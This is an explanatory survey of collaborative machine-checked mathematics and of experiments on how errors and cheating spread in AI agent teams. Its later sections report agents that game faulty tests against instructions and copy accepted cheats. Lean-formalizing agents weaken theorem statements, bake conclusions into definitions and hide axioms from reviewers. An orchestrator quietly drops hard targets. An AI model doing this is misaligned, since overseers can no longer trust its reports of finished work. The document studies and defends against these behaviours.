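| Result | Uses | Original statement | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | If n divides a × b, then n divides a or b | True for prime n only |
| B | A | If n divides a², then n divides a | Stated for prime n only |
| C | Nothing | Every fraction has a form in lowest terms | Unchanged |
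| D | B and C | √n is not a fraction | Stated for prime n only |
| E | D | The side and diagonal of a square can't both be whole numbers | Unchanged, but the proof needs an extra line |

Result A is false as first written, because 6 divides 2 × 3 but divides neither 2 nor 3. A contributor who tries to prove it in Lean gets stuck, finds the counterexample and adds the condition that n is prime. Lean then rejects the proof of B, which applies A to every n, so somebody has to add the condition there too, and that breaks D. Nobody has to look at C, and the change stops at E. Because E uses D only for √2, the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, its statement stays the same and its proof needs only one more line to say that 2 is prime.

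If E had been about √6, the correction would have left it without a proof. The number √6 is not a fraction, but 6 isn't prime, so the corrected D doesn't cover it and E would need another argument. Roos's theorem on lim¹ also lacked a hypothesis, and in that case nobody had a list of the results that used it.

The blueprint's graph is less reliable than the proofs behind it because people enter the dependencies and mark results as finished by hand. The software's documentation, reproduced in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), includes a command that checks whether every Lean result named in the blueprint exists, but this doesn't show that each Lean statement matches the prose beside it. A blueprint is useful for planning work and tracing what a correction affects, but the final check should be Lean's list of the axioms the theorem depends on.

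### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist in Bonn, asked for a machine check because he was worried about his own proof. He and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, a new foundation for subjects that combine algebra with distance and continuity. To extend it to the real numbers, they needed a theorem about what they called liquid vector spaces.

In December 2020 Scholze issued a challenge on Buzzard's Xena Project blog. He wrote that he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and that he still had some small doubts because he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were reading his lectures, but as far as he knew all had stopped before this proof. He also thought the theorem might be his most important. Scholze knew that his reputation didn't guarantee that a proof was correct, because experts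 had once accepted one of his that turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

Johan Commelin led the volunteers who took up the challenge. They used Massot's template to write a blueprint that broke the proof into small formal targets. They began with the central technical theorem, the part Scholze doubted most. They finished that part by the end of May 2021 and the full theorem in July 2022.

The proof was essentially correct. Scholze reported in June 2021 that the team had found only small slips, though one had worried him for a day. It concerned the size of an element in a quotient, a space in which many different vectors count as the same element. The element's size is the infimum of the sizes of those vectors, the largest number that none of them falls below. There may be no vector of that size, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have infimum 0 although none of them is 0. An argument that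 picks the smallest vector may therefore fail because no smallest vector exists. The remedy is to take a vector whose size is slightly above the infimum and check that the excess does not invalidate later steps.

Fixing the problem took only minor changes, but Scholze thought an informal check would probably have missed it. The team also had to correct a hypothesis in one of the lemmas. Scholze said these were exactly the kind of oversight that had worried him, because the proof's estimates were so tight that it might have failed if some constants had been quite different from what he had claimed.

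Scholze also learned why his proof worked. When he issued the challenge, he could follow each step but didn't understand why the argument had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated system. The formalization required a lot of convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents or holes, which made him realise that the key step replaces a non-convex problem about real numbers with a convex one about whole numbers. An orchestrator that receives a checked proof from a worker learns that the lemma is true, but may not learn why the proof works.

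Scholze had found it almost impossible to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once. But Commelin told him that he had formalized much of it while seeing only one or two steps ahead, because Lean always displayed exactly what remained to be proved. Such a narrow view does little harm in Lean, because the parts have to fit before the proof compiles.

This does not protect against bad definitions. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) discusses a 2022 talk in which Commelin warned that definitions could make a proof trivial, by accident or malice. The team therefore added examples that readers could use to test whether the objects in the theorem behaved as they should. Such examples are good evidence that the definitions are right, but they can't prove it.

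### Twenty-two million implications

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to test this way of working on a problem that was still unsolved. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that Polymath relied on human moderators to review and combine contributions, which could not work for millions of statements.

The project studied magmas, which are sets with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into one. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, and the participants wanted to know, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

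A single example can show that one law doesn't imply another. On the set of rock, paper and scissors, for instance, x ◇ y can be defined as the winner, or as x if the two are the same. The order doesn't matter, so the commutative law holds. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock, so the associative law fails. The commutative law therefore doesn't imply the associative law. The same example also refutes every other implication from a law that holds for it to one that doesn't.

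Computers searched all of the roughly 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements in 165 processor-hours. 524 of these tables were enough to refute 13.6 million implications. There were far too many five-element tables to search, so participants looked for promising families instead. One family used ordinary arithmetic, with x ◇ y = ax + by for chosen numbers a and b.

Proving that one law implies another usually means substituting into the first until it turns into the second. The participants left most of this to automated theorem provers, which search for such proofs without human guidance. Of the 8,178,279 true implications (including each law's implication of itself), only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The others follow because implications form chains and swapping the operands in every operation turns one true implication into another.

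People mostly contributed ideas that settled whole classes of cases. They discussed these ideas in an online chat, then claimed a task on a public board, where only one person could hold each task at a time. Software checked the Lean code they submitted, and an organiser reviewed it. In an earlier formalization project, Tao had recorded by hand who was working on what. Automating this gave the organisers more time for reviews and for helping people who were stuck.

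### Accepting work from strangers

The contributors had varied backgrounds, and some submitted proofs that a program had generated. As in Flyspeck, the source of a proof didn't matter, because the proof assistant rejected invalid ones. The project also guarded against proofs, perhaps from AI tools, that might exploit a weakness in Lean. One program replayed every proof through the kernel from scratch, and another, lean4lean, checked the proofs with a separately written kernel. The project allowed only a short list of axioms and banned a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler.

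A contributor with an informal proof could enter the result as a "conjecture" until somebody formalized it. The label marked the result as an unchecked lemma.

Lean verified only part of what the Equational Theories Project announced. Separate Lean proofs of all 22 million answers would have taken too long to compile, so the participants formalized 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, less than 3% of the total. Software outside Lean derived the rest from these, and a bug in it could produce a wrong answer even if every proof were correct. The risk is probably small, because the derivation rules are simple and many bugs would show up as an implication marked both true and false. Bolan and colleagues note that somebody could in principle prove the entire result in Lean.

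They also point out that Lean can't check the scripts that generate problems, draw the charts or run Lean itself. A simple indexing error could produce large numbers of false conjectures. Contributors would waste time on them, but no false theorem would result.

The design had some flaws. The participants developed a theory of free magmas before realising that Lean's mathematical library already had one, and by then switching seemed too much trouble. They also put the whole initial list of laws in one file, which made some files excessively large. Bolan and colleagues attribute such problems to having too few maintainers at the start.

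The prose of the project's paper has no checker either. The paper says the search of small tables refuted 13,632,566 implications, or 96.3% of the false ones, but its own total of 13,855,357 false implications makes the share 98.4%. The slip is harmless, and typical of the errors that can enter when a person summarises a correct result.

### The last cases

About two dozen refutations resisted the standard methods, and some needed infinite tables. For example, the law

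x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)

does not imply

x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x,

but every finite magma that obeys the upper law also obeys the lower one, so a search of finite tables could run forever without finding a counterexample. One that works uses all the whole numbers, positive and negative, with x ◇ y equal to 2x minus half of y, where the half is rounded down. The upper law then always holds. Putting x = 1 into the lower one gives 1 ◇ 1 = 2, then 2 ◇ 1 = 4, then 1 ◇ 4 = 0 and finally 0 ◇ 1 = 0, when the answer should have been 1.

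For harder cases, the participants built infinite tables one entry at a time, following rules that kept one law intact while making the other fail. The hardest case, proving that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took months and required several methods. Contributors repeatedly refined the proof's blueprint as they formalized it, and several people wrote the final version in just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The work was more like an ordinary research collaboration than the mass production that had settled most of the other questions.

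Participants in the Equational Theories Project answered the last of its main questions on 14 April 2025. They had also asked which implications hold for finite magmas. One of those questions, whether law 677 implies law 255, remained open, along with its mirror image. The participants suspect that law 677 doesn't imply law 255, but most of their techniques have failed to settle the question.

### What still depended on a few people

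Even within Polymath8, who could take part depended on how easy the work was to check. A computer can easily confirm that a pattern of numbers is admissible and measure its width. By the end of June 2013, the project had an online database of the narrowest known patterns and was accepting submissions, so people with little background in the field could compete to improve them. A new argument for lowering k couldn't be checked this way, so a few experts had to read it.

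Easy checking also let people work in parallel and use results they didn't understand. These were its main benefits in the Lean projects, and agents could gain them too.

Someone still had to decide what to check. This was unusually easy in the Equational Theories Project because the participants could list every question on the day they started. The Liquid Tensor Experiment needed Scholze's proof and a blueprint by people who understood the proof well enough to divide it into parts. Polymath8 depended on Tao to see how an advance in one group could help another. In all three, a few people also had to judge whether the definitions and statements were the right ones or whether an approach was worth more effort.

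Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers of a large formal project to the principal investigator and senior researchers of a big laboratory, who need to understand the work as a whole but have little time for details. They recommend appointing enough maintainers before inviting contributors, because bad early choices become hard to undo once others have built on them.

Kowalski drew a similar lesson from Polymath8. He thought its paper contained exceptionally few mistakes for its length, but warned that a paper written without "a strong guiding hand like Tao's" could have serious problems if its authors worked independently and didn't fully master every part. Castryck, who had searched for narrow patterns, admitted that he didn't understand every detail of the paper. He found this somewhat uncomfortable as a co-author, but thought it might be inherent in the project's production-line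 way of working.

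## Experiments on how errors and cheating spread in agent teams

Participants in Polymath8 found the mistake in k within two days because other people needed the number. Researchers can test whether agents would do as well by planting a mistake in a team's work, running the team hundreds of times and counting how often the mistake reaches the final answer. Experiments so far suggest that agents readily build on a false claim once it is in the material they work from. A central agent that reviews the work stops many errors in some designs and spreads them in others.

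### When a team does better than one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task and checks the parts before combining them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets workers talk to one another.

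The researchers ran these five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, or very roughly 3,600 words.

The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. On a financial analysis benchmark, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralised teams 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. These tasks divide well because one worker can study a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations.

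In PlanCraft, a benchmark in which agents make objects in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, centralised teams 28.2% and independent teams 17.0%, which is 70.0% below the single-agent rate. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one worker research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third worker's job was necessary, and the messages between them used up much of the budget.

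Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%). Teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks by itself, and this result held up best in the researchers' statistical checks. Newer models have passed that level on many benchmarks. But people build hierarchies for research problems that are too large for one agent, where a single agent's success rate may be close to zero.

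### Two measures of error amplification

The study's best-known figures are that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures come from the less intuitive of the two measures Kim and colleagues used, and they don't mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers.

The task-level measure is a simple ratio:

task-level amplification = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails.

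Averaged over the six benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, a ratio of 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.18. Centralised teams failed 53.7%, a ratio of 1.01. Kim and colleagues put the usual range at about 1.1 to 1.3. A team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1 / 0.534, or 1.87, so no team could have reached 17.2 on this measure.

The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. A single agent scores 1 by definition, while decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. A misread message that leads two workers to do useless work should count towards this measure even if the team recovers and gives the right answer.

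Each kind of team has only one trace-level score, which the researchers applied to all six benchmarks. Once they accounted for other team features, such as efficiency and overhead, the score by itself did not significantly predict success. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is therefore weak evidence about how many false conclusions a hierarchy would deliver.

The study's breakdown of errors by type is more informative. Agents left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Contradictions were also rarer under an orchestrator. An orchestrator that compares its workers' results can thus restore missing context as well as lose it. However, giving workers extra channels led to more misunderstandings and clashes between agents, which affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones.

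### A wrong number becomes a conclusion

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tracks errors through a chain of four agents. The first copies figures from a company's filings, the second does calculations with them, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews it. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer can check whether the report is internally consistent but not whether it matches the filings.

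In their worked example, Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the first agent reports it as $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The third writes that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the fourth approves the report as sound. If the previous year's figure was right, costs had actually fallen by about 4%. Anyone with the filing could have fixed the first agent's error by correcting one number, but the final report also includes an explanation for a rise in costs that never happened.

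Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the first agent's answers to 140 questions, mostly by changing an amount by 15% to 40%. They asked the model GPT-4o, which could not see the filings, to flag suspicious claims at each stage. It flagged 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output, 60.4% after the calculations, 53.2% in the written report and 50.9% after the review. A program that compared the numbers with the correct ones did better, but its rate also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. Every error was caught by GPT-4o or the program at some stage, but both missed 23.7% of the errors in the final report.

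Part of this decline may be harmless, because agents sometimes leave a figure out. In a separate run without any checks, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report.

In another version of the pipeline, an automatic check at each handoff marked wrong numbers and gave the next agent a correction. Singh and Pawar use the term "escape rate" for the share of planted errors that a check misses. This rate is a rough measure of distillation loss, since it shows how hard an error is to recognise after each rewriting. The second column of this table gives the published rates, which count all 346 errors at every handoff, including those that earlier checks had already removed. The last column corrects for this by using the share of planted numbers still in the text.

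| What the check examined | Escape rate, all planted errors | Planted numbers still in the text | Escape rate, those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied figures | 24.6% | 96.8% | 22% |
| Calculations | 48.3% | 70.2% | 26% |
| Written report | 89.3% | 24.6% | 57% |

The corrected rates still rise, but most of the increase comes when calculations are written up as prose. The check caught more than 40% of the wrong numbers it was given, though a reader who saw only the 89.3% would conclude that almost nothing can be caught by then.

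Singh and Pawar multiply their three rates to predict that 10.6% of errors would get through all the checks, while the measured survival rate was 16.2%. Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks are independent, but they mostly caught the same errors. The first check alone caught 75.4% and all three together caught 76.9%, whereas independent checks would have caught 89.4%. The later checks added almost nothing, which is close to the result in the simple error model, where a second reviewer with the same blind spots added nothing.

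A single check at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place, hardly better than no check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, their comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking early, because no agent remained to correct the errors that the final check detected. All the checks also used a list of correct numbers, which a research team would not have. A safer conclusion is that a figure should be checked while its source is still at hand.

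Corrections also had drawbacks. In about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent failed to replace it with the right one. An evaluator that scored only internal consistency gave the corrected reports 3.93 out of 5 and the reports with only a final check 4.44, even though far more of those contained false numbers. A manager who judges reports by how well they read would also prefer the reports with only a final check.

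### A false claim that comes back from several directions

Many agent teams exchange messages over several rounds, so an agent can receive the same false claim from several other agents that all got it from one source, whereas an agent in a line meets an error only once. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied this in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. They planted a single false claim and modelled its spread much as epidemiologists model a disease. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated or depended on it, but not if the output mentioned the claim only to reject it.

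Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. In the next round, the model gives

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))].

The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The number β is the chance that one of these agents, after adopting the claim, passes it on in a given round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim.

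Suppose an agent that doesn't yet hold the claim reads messages from two colleagues, one who certainly holds it and one who holds it with probability 0.5. With β = 0.5, the agent has a 0.5 probability of not being influenced by the first colleague and a 0.75 probability of not being influenced by the second, so it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.75, or 62.5%. If δ is 0.1 and the colleagues' probabilities stay the same, the agent's probability of holding the claim after another round is 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.625, or about 80%.

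Xie and colleagues fitted this formula to four team layouts. The average final probability of adoption was 100% in teams with a central hub, 98% in decentralised teams, 92% in layered teams and 82% in layered teams whose members also talked to others in their own layer. The fitted value of δ was zero for the hub and at most 0.025 in the other layouts, which means that agents almost never gave up the claim once they had adopted it.

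For the hub, β was 0.67. If one worker keeps repeating the claim, the hub adopts it with probability 67% after one round, 89% after two and 96% after three. It then passes the claim to every other worker. While few agents hold the claim, the formula predicts that it will spread if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) is larger for more densely connected teams. A team whose hub exchanges messages with four workers has a ρ of 2, so βρ is 1.34, and δ can't exceed 1. In this model, correcting agents after they adopt the claim therefore can't prevent the early spread, because each one has already had a chance to pass it on. Preventing it would require making the agents less likely to adopt the claim.

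Xie and colleagues' remedy is to record where each claim came from and intervene when a false one starts to spread. The record is in effect a dependency graph built while the agents write. The remedy prevented the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. In the AI Village, such a record could have shown that the belief in 93 contacts came from a single invention by o3, however many agents repeated it.

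### For and against a central checker

A hub can pass a false claim to every other agent, but it is also well placed to stop one. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) describes tests of six systems on four tasks, with some agents made to produce mistakes. The results favoured hierarchical teams, which lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In the hierarchical design, one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, so some of the benefit may have come from their conversation. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector to review messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

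Letting agents send work back for revision can also limit the damage from faults. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three agent systems by altering instructions, rewriting messages or sending them to the wrong agents. One fault deliberately causes distillation loss by removing words such as "likely" from a finding. Another tells an agent to trust a colleague unconditionally. Designs with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused a linear pipeline to collapse.

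A loop helps only if some agent notices that something is wrong. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a later set of tests, found that retrying did not repair hidden faults. More capable models don't fully solve the problem either. Jia and colleagues found that advanced models reasoned better but were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed them more strictly.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on an orchestrator. The study examined failed tasks in four areas, including software and online research, and attributed only 32.4% of failures to individual workers and most of the rest to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's job gets harder as the record of earlier work grows, and models that reasoned well on isolated tasks often failed as orchestrators because this record crowded out their reasoning.

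That seems to conflict with a result from Kim and colleagues, who tested teams that mixed strong and weak models. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Both findings could hold if the orchestrator's position is more of a problem than the model that fills it. A stronger orchestrator helps little if it still has to manage too much history or if its workers' reports are wrong. Gorenstein, for example, knew as much about finite simple groups as almost anyone, but he still announced a complete proof based on a bad report.

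A hub that can examine the evidence itself has a good chance of stopping an error before it reaches other workers. In Singh and Pawar's example, the reviewer had only a well-written report and approved the false conclusion. This suggests giving a checker access to the sources and intermediate results, even if it has time to open only a few of them. An orchestrator that sees only summaries adds another opportunity for distillation loss.

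### Cheating that a check has accepted

The agents discussed so far spread errors while trying to do the task properly. Agents also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in how their work is graded, which AI researchers call reward hacking. An accepted cheat is more dangerous than an unchecked lemma because it is labelled as checked.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade gaming the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could thus be honest and fail, or break the rule and pass. (Vaid counts an agent again in each round of an experiment.)

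Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any colleague's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

Cheating spread through a shared record of the team's submissions. Of the agents that saw a colleague's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than copying a colleague's.

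Vaid separated the effect of seeing a cheat from the effect of its approval by changing only the label. With the cheat marked as accepted, 96% of agents cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater reduced this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents that cheating is possible. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

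Warnings from honest colleagues worked best early, before the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't say whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. A similar warning placed as a note in the record made almost no difference. Among teams whose record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

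Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent was a planted cheater, and no submission carried a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time otherwise.

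Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting new sessions may therefore limit the spread of cheating, but it also removes the agents that could explain their choices in the earlier work.

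Models differed greatly in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. For GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra's share was 17% without such a cheat and 58% with one. About four-fifths of the agents in the experiments ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the experiments' exact percentages mostly reflect that model. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's behaviour in one test may not predict its behaviour in another.

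Vaid reports that Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw agents in a research swarm tell the others about a cheat but have no way to stop it. Vaid's experiments suggest why speaking up may not be enough. Once a check has accepted the cheat, most agents give more weight to the acceptance than to the warning. He recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and giving honest agents a way to have an acceptance reversed.

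### From short tests to research

Most of these experiments tested tasks much smaller than a research project. An attempt in Kim and colleagues' study used less text than a short article, and Singh and Pawar's pipeline had four steps. A project that runs for weeks gives agents more chances to pass on an error. It also gives them more chances to run into the error's consequences, as the participants in Polymath8 did, whereas a test that ends after one report leaves no time for that.

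The comparison of team layouts used a fixed budget, so each added agent left less reasoning for the others. Companies, by contrast, often add agents to spend more computing power on a problem. The heavy losses on sequential tasks may partly reflect the fixed budget, but such tasks would still be difficult to divide with a larger one.

Planting errors lets researchers measure how often a mistake survives, but not how often agents make one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example of the second rate from 1,750 runs with four models. One model submitted finished work every time, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of its tasks. If an orchestrator had accepted those submissions without checking them, more than half of the work it combined would have been wrong.

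Natural errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones. Singh and Pawar changed numbers at random, so their reviewing model had no particular reason to make the same mistakes, as it might if the models' errors were correlated. On the other hand, an agent can't notice and correct an error that is planted after it has finished. The experiments can't show which of these opposing effects is larger.

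Some of these findings depend less than others on the age of the models tested. Singh and Pawar used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models would probably flag more implausible numbers. But no reader, however capable, can detect a perfectly plausible false figure from the text alone. The strongest model they tested still missed 13.0% of the errors at the first step, where errors were easiest to see. Vaid's experiments used much newer models, and cheating still spread easily, with one clear exception.

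None of the studies gave a reviewer more work than it could handle. Singh and Pawar's automatic checks added about 0.9 seconds, and Vaid's reviewer read every submission. The experiments are therefore more useful for deciding where to place checks than for estimating how many errors will get through when agents produce work faster than it can be checked. To measure that, researchers could plant errors in a long project, limit how many results reviewers can open, and record how much other work depends on each error by the time someone finds it.

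## Agent teams that turn textbooks and known proofs into Lean

Vaid's agents could cheat because their colleagues' record showed that cheating passed. Agents that write Lean face a much stricter test because the Lean kernel checks their proofs. Several teams of agents have now worked for days or weeks translating whole textbooks into Lean. The mathematics in these books is well established, so the main danger is that an agent writes a formal statement that is weaker than the original and then proves it correctly.

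### A textbook in a week

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how agents formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics by Darij Grinberg. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a language model pick 340 definitions and theorems from the roughly 500-page book as targets. About 30,000 agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 formalized all of them in a week, producing about 130,000 lines of Lean. The run cost roughly $100,000, or $300 per target. The book gives complete proofs, and most of its content was missing from Mathlib, the large shared library that most Lean projects build on.

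No agent was in charge. An ordinary program launched the agents and gave out tasks of a few kinds:

- Sketchers each took a chapter and wrote its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with "sorry" in place of the proofs.
- Provers each took an unproved theorem and tried to fill in the proof.
- Maintainers worked on problems that other agents had reported, such as a missing lemma or a badly organised file.
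- Reviewers judged every proposed change.

A few smaller groups looked for duplicated work, closed reports of problems already solved, and tracked progress on the targets. Only 85 of the 30,000 agents were sketchers, but they wrote the first versions of the statements that thousands of others then tried to prove.

The agents communicated through the project's files. Each worked on its own copy of the code and proposed a change, usually around 100 lines long. If an agent ran into a problem, it could describe it in a short text file in a shared folder for a maintainer to pick up later. Changes to these notes had to pass the same review as changes to the Lean code.

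Two reviewers read each proposed change. One compared the Lean statements with the textbook, and the other checked naming, documentation and organisation. Either could approve the change, ask for revisions or reject it, and a single rejection ended the attempt. Rejection was for work that revision could not fix, such as a proof with a flawed strategy, a duplicate of an existing result, or a change that had lost other agents' code while resolving a conflict. If a reviewer asked for revisions, or the code failed to compile or conflicted with newer work, the change went back to its author, up to ten times.

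Reviewers made up 45% of the agents but used only about 6% of the tokens. Reading a short change takes an agent far fewer tokens than writing one, so agent review could keep pace with production. Humans could not have reviewed 130,000 lines in a week. They spot-checked key statements and definitions. Gloeckle and colleagues are confident in the result overall but accept that some statements may be unfaithful.

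### Where the process failed

Excluding reviewers, which submit no changes of their own, about one in five agents got a change into the shared code, or about 3,500 in total. Technical faults and restarts ended about 6,100 runs. About 4,700 other agents stopped because they thought something else had to happen first.

The checks before a merge became a bottleneck, although reviewing did not. Approved changes entered the shared code one at a time. A change sometimes no longer fit the current code by the time it reached the front of the queue, so its author had to revise it and queue again. Some authors gave up and reported the problem. The system then launched a maintainer to handle each report, and the maintainer's changes joined the same queue.

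Other agents wasted effort on results that the book only cites, such as Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to cover a board with dominoes. The book made the formula's status clear, but the Lean files included the statement without that caveat. Provers therefore treated it as a missing proof and began to develop a large theory that no target needed.

The most serious failures involved definitions. Agents working on different chapters defined the same kind of partition three times. Somebody noticed and wrote a shared definition, which briefly brought the total to four. Two of the chapters switched to the shared version, but about 8,000 lines depended on the remaining original definition, so the agents proved it equivalent to the shared one and left it in place.

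Those definitions were all correct, but the agents also wrote two different definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, and both were wrong. This map takes a grid of numbers that never decrease along a row and always increase down a column, and it swaps the number of 1s with the number of 2s (or of any k and k + 1). A 1 with a 2 directly below it is matched, and both stay as they are. In each row, the map changes some of the unmatched entries so that, for example, three unmatched 1s and one unmatched 2 become one 1 and three 2s. One of the definitions ignored the matching, and the other accounted for it but changed the wrong 2s.

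Provers then proved every lemma that happened to hold for a broken definition. When a lemma was false, they wrote comments and even gave counterexamples, but none of them traced the problem back to the definition and fixed it. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the instructions made this worse by telling provers to concentrate on finishing proofs and reviewers to protect existing code. The error remained despite the evidence several agents had found, because no agent had the task of fixing it.

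The researchers had trouble finding rules that avoided this. When they required agents to document what was blocking them, some became what the paper calls "LLM bureaucrats", which wrote careful explanations of why a distant problem prevented any progress. Looser rules led to more initiative but also more duplication. A few times the researchers stopped the run and started separate agents to report in depth on the remaining targets. The researchers did not study the proofs themselves, but they pressed these agents to look further when something seemed wrong.

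### Twenty-six books and ways around the checker

Several of the same researchers then built a larger system with a real hierarchy. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran it on 26 textbooks and sets of lecture notes for about a week each. It formalized 2,855 of 4,007 targets (71%) in about 480,000 lines of Lean. Results ranged from 175 of 177 targets in a real analysis course to 74 of 185 in a course on Lie groups, which needs much more theory that is missing from Mathlib.

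An orchestrator reads the book and draws up a dependency graph of tasks, so that a worker starts on a theorem only when the results the theorem depends on are ready. The orchestrator never writes Lean. In long runs, its work deteriorated as its record of earlier events grew. It gave workers vague instructions and sometimes stopped assigning difficult targets without reporting this. Zhu and colleagues saw orchestrators struggle with long records in other kinds of tasks too. Rammal and colleagues reduced the problem by having separate agents analyze failures.

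Workers found many ways to satisfy Lean without doing the mathematics. Some kept a theorem's name but replaced its statement with something trivially true. Others wrote the theorem's conclusion into the definition of the objects it was about, leaving nothing to prove. Some proved a weaker fact, for example that two spaces have the same dimension, where the book constructs an explicit correspondence between them. Others hid a "sorry" or an axiom in a minor lemma several levels down. The most disruptive shortcut was to replace a basic object, such as a manifold (a space that looks flat close up), with a much simpler one, because every later theorem about manifolds was then about the wrong object. Stricter reviewing reduced the cheating, but workers responded by hiding axioms in less obvious places.

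Rammal and colleagues added several safeguards. A reviewer must compare the Lean code with the book itself and may not rely on the worker's notes. If the worker has added an assumption, the reviewer must reject the change unless the worker proves that the assumption follows from those in the book. After each merge, software traces what the affected theorems depend on and looks for ten suspicious patterns, such as a proof that merely returns one of its own assumptions. A warning about one lemma appears on every result that depends on it, so it can't get lost in a summary.

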